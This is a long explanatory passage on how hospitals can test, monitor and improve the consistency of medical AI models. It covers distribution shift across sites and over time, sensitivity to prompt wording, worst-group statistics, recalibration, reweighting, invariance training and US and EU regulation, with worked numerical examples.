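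The trial partly supports both sides of the ChatGPT Health dispute. Complete, orderly cases can make a model look more useful than it is to ordinary people, as Ramaswamy and colleagues argued. But a model's follow-up question matters when the first message is incomplete, and their format didn't allow one. The trial also gives reason not to assume that conversation will fix the problem, because participants could converse freely and still did no better than the control group.

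### Whether newer models make the trial outdated

OpenAI objected that the model in the Oxford trial had been phased out. According to CNA, a spokesperson said current ChatGPT models were significantly better at answering health questions and, based on company data, about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

The objection is reasonable for the trial's exact scores, because GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models. The scores shouldn't be used to estimate how people would do with the best chatbots in late 2026. More follow-up questions could reduce the loss from incomplete messages in particular.

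More medical knowledge alone would probably help less. The old models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so most of the loss came from the interaction with participants. A newer chatbot would also need to get the missing details from users and make its main recommendation clear enough to follow. OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions doesn't show whether users answer them or make better decisions afterwards.

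The participants also had to imagine being ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the newspaper that people might use a chatbot differently for their own health. Someone in pain might describe it better than a participant working from a written scenario, or might be too frightened or unwell to answer questions carefully. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models over several messages, with the patient's answers written in advance. This would let a model ask about glucose or breathing before giving advice, without relying on another language model to play the patient. The test would measure whether the model asks useful questions, but the script would always answer them. Only a trial with people could measure how often they leave a question unanswered or ignore the advice.

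## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

Before relying on a model, a hospital can test for distribution shift by comparing the model's results across hospitals, periods, devices and patient groups, and for prompt artifacts by giving the model the same case in several wordings. The hospital has to keep checking once the model is in use, often before it knows the patients' outcomes.

### Reporting the worst group

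An overall score should be accompanied by the worst group's score and its confidence interval. Small groups are difficult to score reliably because they contain very few patients with the condition. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, 5% of them have the condition, and the model finds 80% of the cases in every group.

| Group | Patients | With the condition | Found | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
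|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |
| One of five hospitals | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| Patients over 80 at that hospital | 200 | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| The same patients, one of two scanners | 100 | 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |

For patients over 80 at this hospital, the model might miss anywhere from almost none of the cases to half of them. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side of 80% takes about 60 cases, or about 1,200 patients in that age group. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 250 cases, or 4,900 patients.

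Picking out the worst-performing group also exaggerates how poorly the model does there. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of 20 groups of 10 cases, there is a 92% chance that its measured sensitivity will be 60% or less in at least one group. Testers should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and retest the worst one on new patients before deciding that the model fails there.

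Even a small average loss in accuracy is worth breaking down by patient group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the hypothetical example of a model for unplanned readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole loss fell on a tenth of the patients, the model's accuracy for them would drop by 20 percentage points.

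The SHIFT method tests whether any group of patients above a minimum size has lost more performance than a set tolerance. An expert chooses both limits in advance, which avoids alarms over trivial differences. If SHIFT finds such a loss, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it. It keeps each variable as a possible explanation unless the test rules it out. With few patients, the test can rule out very little, so a long list of possible explanations may only mean that there were too few data.

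### How much of a drop comes from the patients

When a model performs worse at a new hospital, the remedy depends on whether the mix of patients changed or the relation between inputs and outcome did. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop between these two causes. For example, a model may move from hospital A to hospital B, where patients are older and the model makes more errors on older patients than it did at A.

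| Age | Share of patients at A | Share at B | Shared mix | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| All patients | | | | 14% | 34% |

The method compares the two hospitals on a shared mix, which gives most weight to patients who are common at both. If a kind of patient makes up a share p at A and q at B, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). Both age groups get the same weight here, so the shared mix is half and half. The rise in errors then has three parts:

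rise = [E_S(R_A) − E_A(R_A)] + E_S(R_B − R_A) + [E_B(R_B) − E_S(R_B)]

R_A and R_B are the error rates for each kind of patient at the two hospitals, and E_A, E_B and E_S are averages over A's patients, B's patients and the shared mix. With A's error rates, moving from A's patients to the shared mix raises the average error from 14% to 20%. Switching to B's error rates on the shared mix raises it to 25%, and moving to B's patients raises it to 34%. The changed mix of patients accounts for 6 + 9 = 15 points of the 20-point increase, and the changed relation accounts for the other 5.

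The two parts that come from the patient mix can call for different remedies. If the first is large, B has more of the patients on whom the model already performed poorly, and reweighting A's data may help. If the last is large, the model performs poorly on patients who were rare in its training data, and the developer may need to collect data on them. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary. A large middle part may require new labels from B or an additional input.

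Real patients differ in more than age, so the method trains a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart and gives the most weight to patients the classifier can't assign to either hospital. Cai and colleagues tried this on US census data, not on patients. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between those inputs and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A hospital could have the same problem if its records left out the severity of a disease.

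### Dividing a drop among several causes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, can divide a drop among more causes, such as changes in age, in vital signs at a given age, and in mortality for given vital signs. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the parts of the data that changed:

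share of a cause = average, over every order of making the changes, of (error after adding that cause − error before)

The two-hospital example shows why the order matters. Giving hospital A the patient mix of hospital B raises the error rate by 12 points, from 14% to 26%, and then applying B's error rates adds another 8. In the other order, B's error rates add only 2 points, because A has few older patients, and B's patient mix then adds 18. Averaging the two orders gives 15 points for the patient mix and 5 for the error rates. This matches the earlier result only because the shared mix was exactly halfway between the two hospitals' mixes, and the two methods will not usually agree exactly.

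Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to four in the South, using only 250 patients from the South. They also removed some older patients from the training data to create at least one known difference. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

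This result is encouraging but limited. The experiment shows that the method detected the planted difference, but not that 29.5% was the right share for age, because nobody knew what that share should have been.

The user must also tell the method what causes what. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the correct explanation for the same performance drop is a covariate shift if the features cause the outcome, but a prevalence shift if the outcome causes the features. In their analysis of tissue slides from five hospitals, they attributed most of the loss to a changed mix of images, on the assumption that the image determines the label because pathologists label what they see. Someone who assumed that the tumour produces the image could instead describe a new stain as a change in how tumours look, which some authors call concept shift.

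In health records, a single change in practice can look like a change in both the patient mix and the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the earlier lactate example, the new order set changed both how many patients had a result and what having one meant, although neither the patients nor the disease had changed. For this reason, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in what staff record, and when, as a separate kind of shift.

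A hospital can still use these methods to decide what to check first. For example, if most of the drop in performance is attributed to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, it makes sense to check the labels, recording habits and any missing variables before paying for a new model.

### Separating wording from random variation

A test for prompt artifacts starts with real cases and several versions of each, written the way the intended users write. Clinicians who did not write the versions should read them separately and confirm that all versions of a case contain the same clinical facts and call for the same answer. The testers then run every version through the model several times with the settings the hospital will use.

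The next table shows an invented test of three patients. Each patient's case was worded four ways, and the model was run ten times on each wording. The numbers show how often it recommended emergency care.

| Patient | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Variance due to wording | Variance due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2% | 98% |
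| B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% |
| C | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 40% | 60% |

All three patients received emergency advice in 20 of 40 runs, so the totals alone would make the model look equally inconsistent on each. The last two columns come from splitting the variance of a yes/no answer:

p(1 − p) = [variance of p_w between wordings] + [average of p_w(1 − p_w)]

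p_w is the share of "emergency" answers for one wording, and p is the share over all runs. For patient C, the four wordings have shares of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The variance of these shares is 0.10 and the average of p_w(1 − p_w) is 0.15, adding up to the total of 0.25.

Repeating the same prompt would reveal the problem for patient A, because the answers differ from run to run. For patient B, each wording gives the same answer every time, but two of the four wordings give the opposite advice from the other two. A hospital that tested only repeatability would therefore pass the model on patient B.

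Some of the variance will appear to come from wording even if wording has no effect. With four wordings and ten runs of each, this share averages about 8% by chance, so the 2% for patient A is no sign of a wording effect. The average rises to about 27% with three runs of each, and with only one run of each, all the variance appears to come from wording. The testers should therefore compare the observed share with these figures, or shuffle the answers between wordings many times to see what shares chance produces.

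More runs give a more reliable estimate of how each patient's answers split, but estimating how common the problem is more precisely requires more patients. If wording changes the answer for none of 60 patients, the true rate could still be almost 5%. Sixty patients with four wordings and ten runs each make 2,400 responses, which a program can generate easily. Most of the effort goes into having clinicians check the 240 prompts and, if the model answers in free text, settle the responses that automatic scoring can't classify.

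### One external validation or repeated local tests

External validation usually covers only one or a few other hospitals. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that this provides too little evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. Models may also depend on how a hospital works, not only on biology. Youssef and colleagues write that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

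Youssef and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode, where it makes predictions that staff don't see. The hospital compares these predictions with what happened, adjusts the model if necessary and repeats the test at intervals. Software companies already monitor and update their models this way. Youssef and colleagues also point to Epic's switch to a sepsis model that each hospital adjusts to its own patients.

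The results for that newer model support the case for local testing. Even after the adjustment, health systems needed very different alert thresholds, which they could not have learned from a validation study elsewhere.

A hospital without usable records has nothing to test a model on, and might reasonably adopt one that worked in a similar population. However, an earlier version of *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) notes that there are no validated measures of how similar two populations are. Two hospitals with similar patients may also have different equipment and workflows. Youssef and colleagues would still want a pilot phase in silent mode.

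They say less about how much time and work this would take at a small hospital. If a hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 3% of them develop sepsis, it would need a full year in silent mode to collect the 60 cases that give an interval of about 10 points either side, and it would learn almost nothing about separate patient groups. Checking all 2,000 records for missed sepsis, at 10 minutes each, would take about 333 hours. A monthly check would include only about five sepsis cases. Youssef and colleagues point out that even small amounts of local data can help to adjust a model, but a sample large enough for adjustment may be far too small to show that the adjusted model is safe.

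Small hospitals could pool their results, particularly if they use the same record system and laboratory, or the vendor could run the tests for them. Pooling gives more cases but can hide a failure at one hospital, and a vendor has an interest in the result. External validation is still useful for rejecting weak models before anyone spends a year on them, but it can't replace a local test, especially for models that use health records, whose meaning varies most between hospitals.

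### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

A hospital can't score a prediction of death within 30 days until the 30 days have passed and staff have coded the outcome. In the meantime, it can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. A rising rate of missing inputs is one warning sign, and it accompanied worsening calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems.

Input-drift tests compare recent patients with earlier ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one input at a time. For every possible value, such as a heart rate of 90, it compares the share of patients below that value in each period, then uses the largest gap. Other methods compare all the inputs together. One trains a classifier to distinguish recent patients from earlier ones. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the inputs have changed.

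A statistically significant change isn't necessarily an important one. With 10,000 patients in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 2 percentage points. With 100 patients in each, the gap must be about 19 points. A large hospital will therefore get alarms over trivial changes, while a small one may miss serious ones. Testing 50 inputs would also produce two or three alarms a month on average, even if nothing had changed, if each input were tested monthly.

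In Guan and Zhou's January 2026 study of a pathology model, input tests flagged both new hospitals, although performance fell at only one. The researchers first measured how much batches of 5,000 images from the reference hospitals differed from the full reference set, then expressed the difference at each new hospital as a multiple of that normal variation. They also calculated a confidence index:

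confidence index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

Here p is the predicted probability of a tumour. The index is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. Calculating it does not require knowing the diagnoses.

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input difference, two general distance measures | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Input difference, Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
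| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

Unlike the input measures, the confidence index moved in the same direction as the AUROC at both hospitals. Guan and Zhou suggest using input tests as an early warning and confidence as a more direct sign of harm.

The evidence for the confidence index is thin. The researchers divided each hospital's images into 20 batches, but batches from one hospital share a scanner and a staining process, so the comparison involves two hospitals rather than 40 independent tests. Also, exactly half the images at every hospital contained tumour, which is rarely true in practice.

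A change in prevalence can shift the index without any loss of performance. Suppose a model gives healthy patients a 5% probability of illness and ill patients 70%. If 10% of patients are ill, the index is 0.85. If an outbreak raises that share to 30%, the index falls to 0.75, although the model separates ill from healthy patients as well as before. This fall is nearly twice as large as the one that accompanied the collapse in AUROC. The index can also miss failures, because a model that relies on a shortcut may give wrong predictions with high confidence.

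Out-of-distribution detection applies a similar idea to individual patients by flagging those whose data look unlike the training data, so that staff can treat the prediction with caution or ignore it. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, compared existing methods on tables of medical data and found that they caught obvious cases but struggled with subtle ones, so a patient who isn't flagged may still be out-of-distribution. In intensive care and in predicting falls, models did worse on the out-of-distribution patients, so a flag can be a useful warning that a prediction is less reliable.

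None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift. If a new treatment halves the risk of death for patients whose records look the same as before, the model's inputs, predictions and confidence stay the same, but it now predicts twice the actual risk. Detecting this error requires outcomes, so a hospital still has to collect them, or have clinicians review a random sample of recent cases while it waits for them.

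A hospital can check a language model without outcome data by running a fixed set of test prompts every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Because the prompts stay the same, a difference larger than the usual variation between runs points to a change in the model or its settings, such as an update by the provider. This check does not detect changes in how patients write, so the hospital would also need to add recent messages to the set from time to time.

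### What US and EU rules require

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a gradual loss of calibration may never appear as any of these. No general rule requires manufacturers to keep measuring an AI model's accuracy after sale, although the FDA can set conditions for particular devices.

The FDA's main guidance on the subject is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, marked "nonbinding" and "not for implementation". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, it covers how and when manufacturers should describe their monitoring plans in applications to sell a device. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made finalising this draft a top priority for the next 12 months, along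 with drafting guidance on generative AI. Finalising it had been a lower priority on the FDA's list for the previous year.

The FDA has finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance, dated August 2025, is nonbinding. But the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that a company using such a plan must carry out the changes exactly as described, so it would also have to run the tests it promised for that device.

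On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is open for comment until 19 October and sets no requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It raises the possibility that manufacturers would have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product after sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Patients would benefit from that exchange only if monitoring caught the failures that earlier tests missed, and signals that don't use outcomes are too weak to guarantee this.

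Some medical software falls outside these rules. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists the conditions under which decision-support software does not count as a device. For example, it must support a health professional and must not analyse medical images. A text-only language model that advises doctors might therefore qualify for this exemption, but one that reads X-rays or advises patients directly would not.

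The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more demanding. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and Article 15 requires those systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently. Medical AI counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. These duties had not begun to apply to medical devices by October 2026. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, but it doesn't prescribe tests for drift.

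No binding rule in the United States or the EU appears to specifically require a test of prompt sensitivity. The FDA's draft definitions of repeatability and reproducibility would fit such a test well, since repeated runs measure repeatability and checked rewordings measure reproducibility. Article 15's requirement of consistent performance might also cover it, but it doesn't mention rewording or set an acceptable flip rate. For now, a hospital that wants this evidence has to run the test itself or make it a condition of buying the model.

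## Methods that make performance more consistent

When a model is unreliable, a hospital can correct its predicted risks, retrain it or replace it with one designed to transfer better. With a language model, the hospital can also control the prompt, combine the answers to several prompts or withhold an answer when those answers disagree.

### Recalibrating the predicted risks

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. The hospital takes recent patients with known outcomes and fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

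logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the model's prediction and p′ is the corrected one. The intercept a moves every predicted risk up or down, and the slope b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. The prior-odds correction for a change in prevalence is the special case where b is 1.

Suppose the fit gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.7. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% has log-odds of 1.386. The corrected log-odds are −0.5 + 0.7 × 1.386 = 0.470, which is a risk of about 62%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 38%, and one of 10% becomes 12%.

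The three patients stay in the same order because, whenever b is above zero, a higher p always gives a higher p′. This means the AUROC can't change. Recalibration can fix a model that ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities. It could not have fixed the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan, which ranked patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63.

A single line fitted to all patients also can't correct errors that cancel out. If a model predicts 20% for everyone, and the true risk is 10% in one half of the patients and 30% in the other, the average is already right and the fit changes nothing. Fitting a separate line to each group would correct this and improve the ranking between the groups, but each line needs enough cases. The small hospital described earlier has about 60 sepsis cases a year, and even refitting only the intercept with that many leaves the odds uncertain by a factor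 of about 1.3 in either direction.

Recalibration also reproduces any fault in the recorded outcomes, as in the earlier example of missing dementia codes.

### Retraining on local data

Retraining can improve ranking as well as calibration because it changes how much weight the model gives each input, but it needs data from far more patients with known outcomes.

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied how the amount of data a hospital has affects which model works best for it. They used nine intensive care databases covering 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. A hospital with very little data of its own does best with an outside model, unchanged. With more data, it does best to refit the outside model to its own patients. Once it has enough data, it does best to train a model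 on its own patients alone, because the outside data no longer add anything.

The boundaries depend on the task and the hospital, so each hospital would have to find its own by testing. An earlier study by Burger and colleagues, which the paper cites, gives a rough rule that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. By that rule, a hospital with 10,000 records of its own would gain about as much from collecting another 10,000 as from increasing its outside data from 100,000 records to 400,000.

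### Importance weighting

If only the mix of patients differs, a developer can retrain on the original data but count some patients more than others. Each patient with features x gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Importance weighting multiplies the model's error on each training patient by a weight w(x), which is how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they are in the training data. Multiplying the training distribution p_source(x) by w(x) gives the new hospital's distribution p_target(x), so the weighted training error equals the error the model would have on the new hospital's patient mix. This holds only if P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given a patient's features, is the same in both places.

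For example, 20% of the training patients might be over 65, compared with 80% at the new hospital. Each older patient then gets a weight of 4 and each younger one 0.25. This weighting makes estimates less precise. Under a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 patients weighted this way carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones.

If only 1% of the training patients were over 65, each would get a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would drop to about 16. The model would then depend mostly on ten older patients. If the training data included no patients over 65, the formula would divide by zero, and reweighting could not make up for their absence.

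Bertsimas and colleagues tried weighting on surgical cancer patients from their six hospitals. They took the target distribution from a published meta-analysis to avoid fitting the model to one particular hospital. They sorted each training cohort into eight bands of predicted recurrence risk and weighted each band by its share in the meta-analysis divided by its share in the cohort. A second version also weighted patients by features such as tumour size.

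At least one version improved average calibration at the other hospitals for three of the five cohorts treated with surgery alone. Weighting by risk band improved it for four of the five cohorts that also received chemotherapy, by about 5% to more than 50%. Ranking barely changed.

The risk-band weights can't correct for concept shift, although Bertsimas and colleagues describe them as doing so. A patient's band depends only on the patient's features, so the weights change how much each kind of patient counts but not the recurrence rate within each kind. The improvement more likely comes from training on a patient mix closer to that of the other hospitals.

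They also tested the simpler strategy of choosing the model whose original patients had the most similar five-year recurrence rate. For every surgery-only cohort, this picked the model with the best or second-best calibration. But a well-calibrated model can still be of little use. The model from Graz, in Austria, was well calibrated for patients in Cleveland, but it gave most of them risks between 20% and 45%, so using it to choose treatment was hardly better than giving everyone chemotherapy. A hospital that knows its own recurrence rate could also use that rate to adjust the intercept of a model that ranks patients better.

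### Training a model to ignore the hospital

Invariance methods use data from several hospitals to find patterns that hold in all of them. One approach trains two networks against each other. The first turns a patient's record into a list of numbers and uses them to predict the outcome, while the second uses the same numbers to predict the hospital. The first network's penalty falls when its own prediction is right and when the second network's prediction is wrong, so it learns to discard information that identifies the hospital.

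In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) combined this with a penalty that applies when the best way to predict the outcome from those numbers differs between hospitals. They trained on data from three hospitals and tested on a fourth, predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours.

| | Ordinary training | Practice-invariant training |
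|---|---|---|
| AUROC, training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC, new hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Calibration error, new hospital | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Hospital guessed correctly | 72.1% | 39.7% |

At the new hospital, the AUROC rose by 2.3 points and the calibration error fell by 29%. Without the second network the AUROC there was 0.831, and without the extra penalty it was 0.834, so both parts seem to contribute.

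These figures are hard to assess. Zhang and Li say their data are health records from four hospital systems, but they don't name the hospitals or the dataset, and they don't report patient numbers or confidence intervals. Readers therefore can't confirm that the data are real rather than simulated, or judge whether a difference of 2.3 points at one hospital could be due to chance.

The method also forces a model to make errors when disease rates really do differ between hospitals. In the shortcut example, 40% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B had pneumonia. Even perfect diagnoses would reveal something about the hospital, because most positive results would come from A. A model whose diagnoses reveal nothing about the hospital has to call the same share of patients positive at both. Whatever that share is, the model's error rates at the two hospitals must average at least 17.5%,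 half the 35-point gap in pneumonia rates.

Anchor regression, the method that Londschien and colleagues used, lets the developer choose how strongly to enforce invariance. It adds a penalty when a model's errors don't average out to zero within each hospital:

loss = Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ over hospitals of [number of patients × (average error)²]

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. For example, one model might have a mean squared error of 10 but predict 1 unit too high on average at one hospital and 1 unit too low at another. A second model might have a mean squared error of 12 but no average error at either hospital. Under ordinary regression, the first model has the lower loss. With γ = 5, the first model's loss per patient rises to 10 + 4 × 1 = 14, while the second model's stays at 12, so the second model is chosen.

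The penalty is based on the idea that some relationships hold more consistently from place to place than others. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere. Their use also predicts death, because doctors tend to give them to the sickest patients, but the strength of that association depends on local prescribing.

Londschien and colleagues extended the method to decision trees and used it to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury and two related blood measurements. It improved predictions on databases left out of training, most of all on the least similar ones. The three databases they expected to differ most came from a Chinese children's hospital, Chinese patients with suspected infection, and a Chicago network with sparser records.

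### Whether special methods beat pooling the data

Pooling the data from every hospital and training as usual is surprisingly hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of this approach a persistent puzzle. The paper cites a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which carefully tuned ordinary training outperformed the specialised methods on average, and a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training did so again.

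The standard benchmarks for such comparisons consist mostly of photographs and drawings, so their results may not apply to medicine. But Londschien and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of intensive care data in which many specialised methods performed little better than simple baselines.

By contrast, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that several invariance methods clearly beat ordinary training at diagnosing eye disease in retinal images from unfamiliar sources, and that its own method did better still. However, researchers who propose a method have less reason to tune the baseline thoroughly, and tuning changed the result in the 2021 comparison.

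A hospital offered a specialised model should therefore ask how it compares with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same pooled data and tuned with equal care. However, pooling data can itself create a shortcut, as it did with pneumonia.

### Choosing predictors from a causal diagram

A developer can also leave out inputs whose meaning is likely to change between sites. To identify them, the developer can draw a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The developer adds a point for whatever differs between sites, such as prescribing policy, and draws arrows from it to the variables it affects.

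Butler and colleagues give the example of predicting severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. One clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, and another at the first signs. If 60 of every 100 patients on the drug at the first clinic developed severe dementia within two years, compared with 20 at the second, a model trained at the first clinic that relied on the prescription would predict three times as many cases among the second clinic's patients on the drug as occurred. The diagram has an arrow from prescribing policy to the prescription but not to the blood marker, so the marker is the safer predictor.

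Researchers disagree about which variables to keep. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one rule that keeps only the causes of the outcome and another that keeps the Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting the outcome. The Markov blanket includes effects of the outcome as well as its causes.

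Keeping only causes makes sense for predicting a future heart attack, but it would be useless for most diagnosis, where symptoms, blood tests and scans are all effects of the disease. A better test, from Butler and colleagues, is where the change enters the diagram. A symptom remains useful if the disease only becomes more common, but it stops being reliable if there is a change in how the disease produces it or how staff record it.

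Butler and colleagues support their framework with worked examples rather than trials, but Pike's intensive care models performed nearly as well without the timing and frequency of measurements. Removing an unstable input can reduce performance much more when that input is also the most informative. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that unstable inputs can still help if the shift is weak, and that real diagrams are often incomplete or wrong.

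### ADAPT and the ageing of suicide-risk models

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADAPT, a method to slow a model's decline over time. ADAPT fits a separate regression model to each past year's data and to the current year's. It then blends these models and keeps the blends that predict well enough on a held-out sample of current patients. Each remaining blend represents a possible future, and ADAPT looks for the model that would do best in the worst of these futures.

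The researchers tested ADAPT on 412,943 patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The models predicted a recorded suicide attempt within a year, using 103 features of the health record along with age, sex and race. They also applied the Boston models to patients at Duke, in North Carolina. The table gives average AUROCs. The two right-hand columns show results on patients from 2020 for models trained only on earlier years.

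| Method | Boston, same year | Duke, same year | Boston, 2020 | Duke, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

TransGLM pulls the current model towards similar past ones, and maximin guards against the worst case among the yearly models without favouring recent patients. ADAPT performed best in every column, and pooling was the best or nearly the best of the alternatives. Training on the current year alone did worse than pooling throughout, which suggests that discarding old data whenever a model is retrained can hurt performance.

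ADAPT's performance also declined more slowly over time. ADAPT models trained eight years before the test had lost 7.65% of their AUROC above chance, compared with 12.1% for pooling and more than 17% for training on a single year. Retraining was still useful, however. On the 2020 patients, an ordinary pooled model trained on data up to 2019 scored 0.888, while ADAPT trained on data up to 2015 scored 0.863.

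The mathematics suggests that ADAPT's gains come from making up for a shortage of current data rather than from preparing for the future. After a simplifying approximation, ADAPT picks the acceptable blend closest to the current year's model. With the cut-off that Xiong and colleagues chose, the current model is itself acceptable whenever it predicts the held-out patients at least as well as the best blend of past models, and ADAPT then returns it unchanged. Past data therefore affect the result only when the current year has too few patients to give a good model. In simulations, ADAPT converged on the current-year model as the amount of current data grew.

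The derivation assumes that the mix of patients' features will stay the same, but ADAPT is meant to withstand problems such as changes in diagnostic codes, which alter those features. The study also did not report calibration. It used 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one, so the predicted risks would need recalibrating before a clinic could use them.

### Fixed templates and intake forms

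The simplest protection against rewording is to fix the wording of the questions. A doctor might choose a finding from a menu, and the software would insert it into a set question. Sadanandan and Behzadan's results show that this would help most with paraphrases that switch between asking whether a finding is present and asking whether it is absent. Those paraphrases kept the meaning but changed 25% to 35% of answers, whereas swapping single words changed the fewest. The kind of rewording generally mattered more than the choice of model.

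A fixed question template removes variation caused by wording, but the answers can still be wrong. In an example from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, MedGemma-4B was asked "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, and its answers differed by 9.4 in log-odds. Counting only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" was 99.98% for the first question and 35% for the second. A hospital that used only one of these wordings would get the same answer every time and would not see that the other wording gave the opposite answer. Hospitals should therefore test several wordings against known diagnoses before choosing a template, and repeat the test when they change models.

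An intake form does something similar for patients' messages. It asks for the main symptom, when it started and how bad it is, so typos and tone are less likely to reach the model. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from models doing better on cases written in a clinician's voice than in a patient's.

But a form records only the information it has fields for, and it loses any clues in tone about how ill the patient is. Its headings can also lead to invented details, as the checklist did in the cancer study.

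### Averaging over several wordings

Software can also run a prompt several times and take the most common answer. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, recommends three to five runs. In its example, a model rates a heart-failure patient's risk of readmission as high in four out of five runs, which the tutorial says increases confidence in that rating. It also cautions that the method needs more computation and that the consensus can still be biased.

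Repeating one prompt removes random variation but not the effect of its wording. For patient B in the previous section's hypothetical test, five runs of any one wording would all have given the same answer, so the software has to vary the wording as well.

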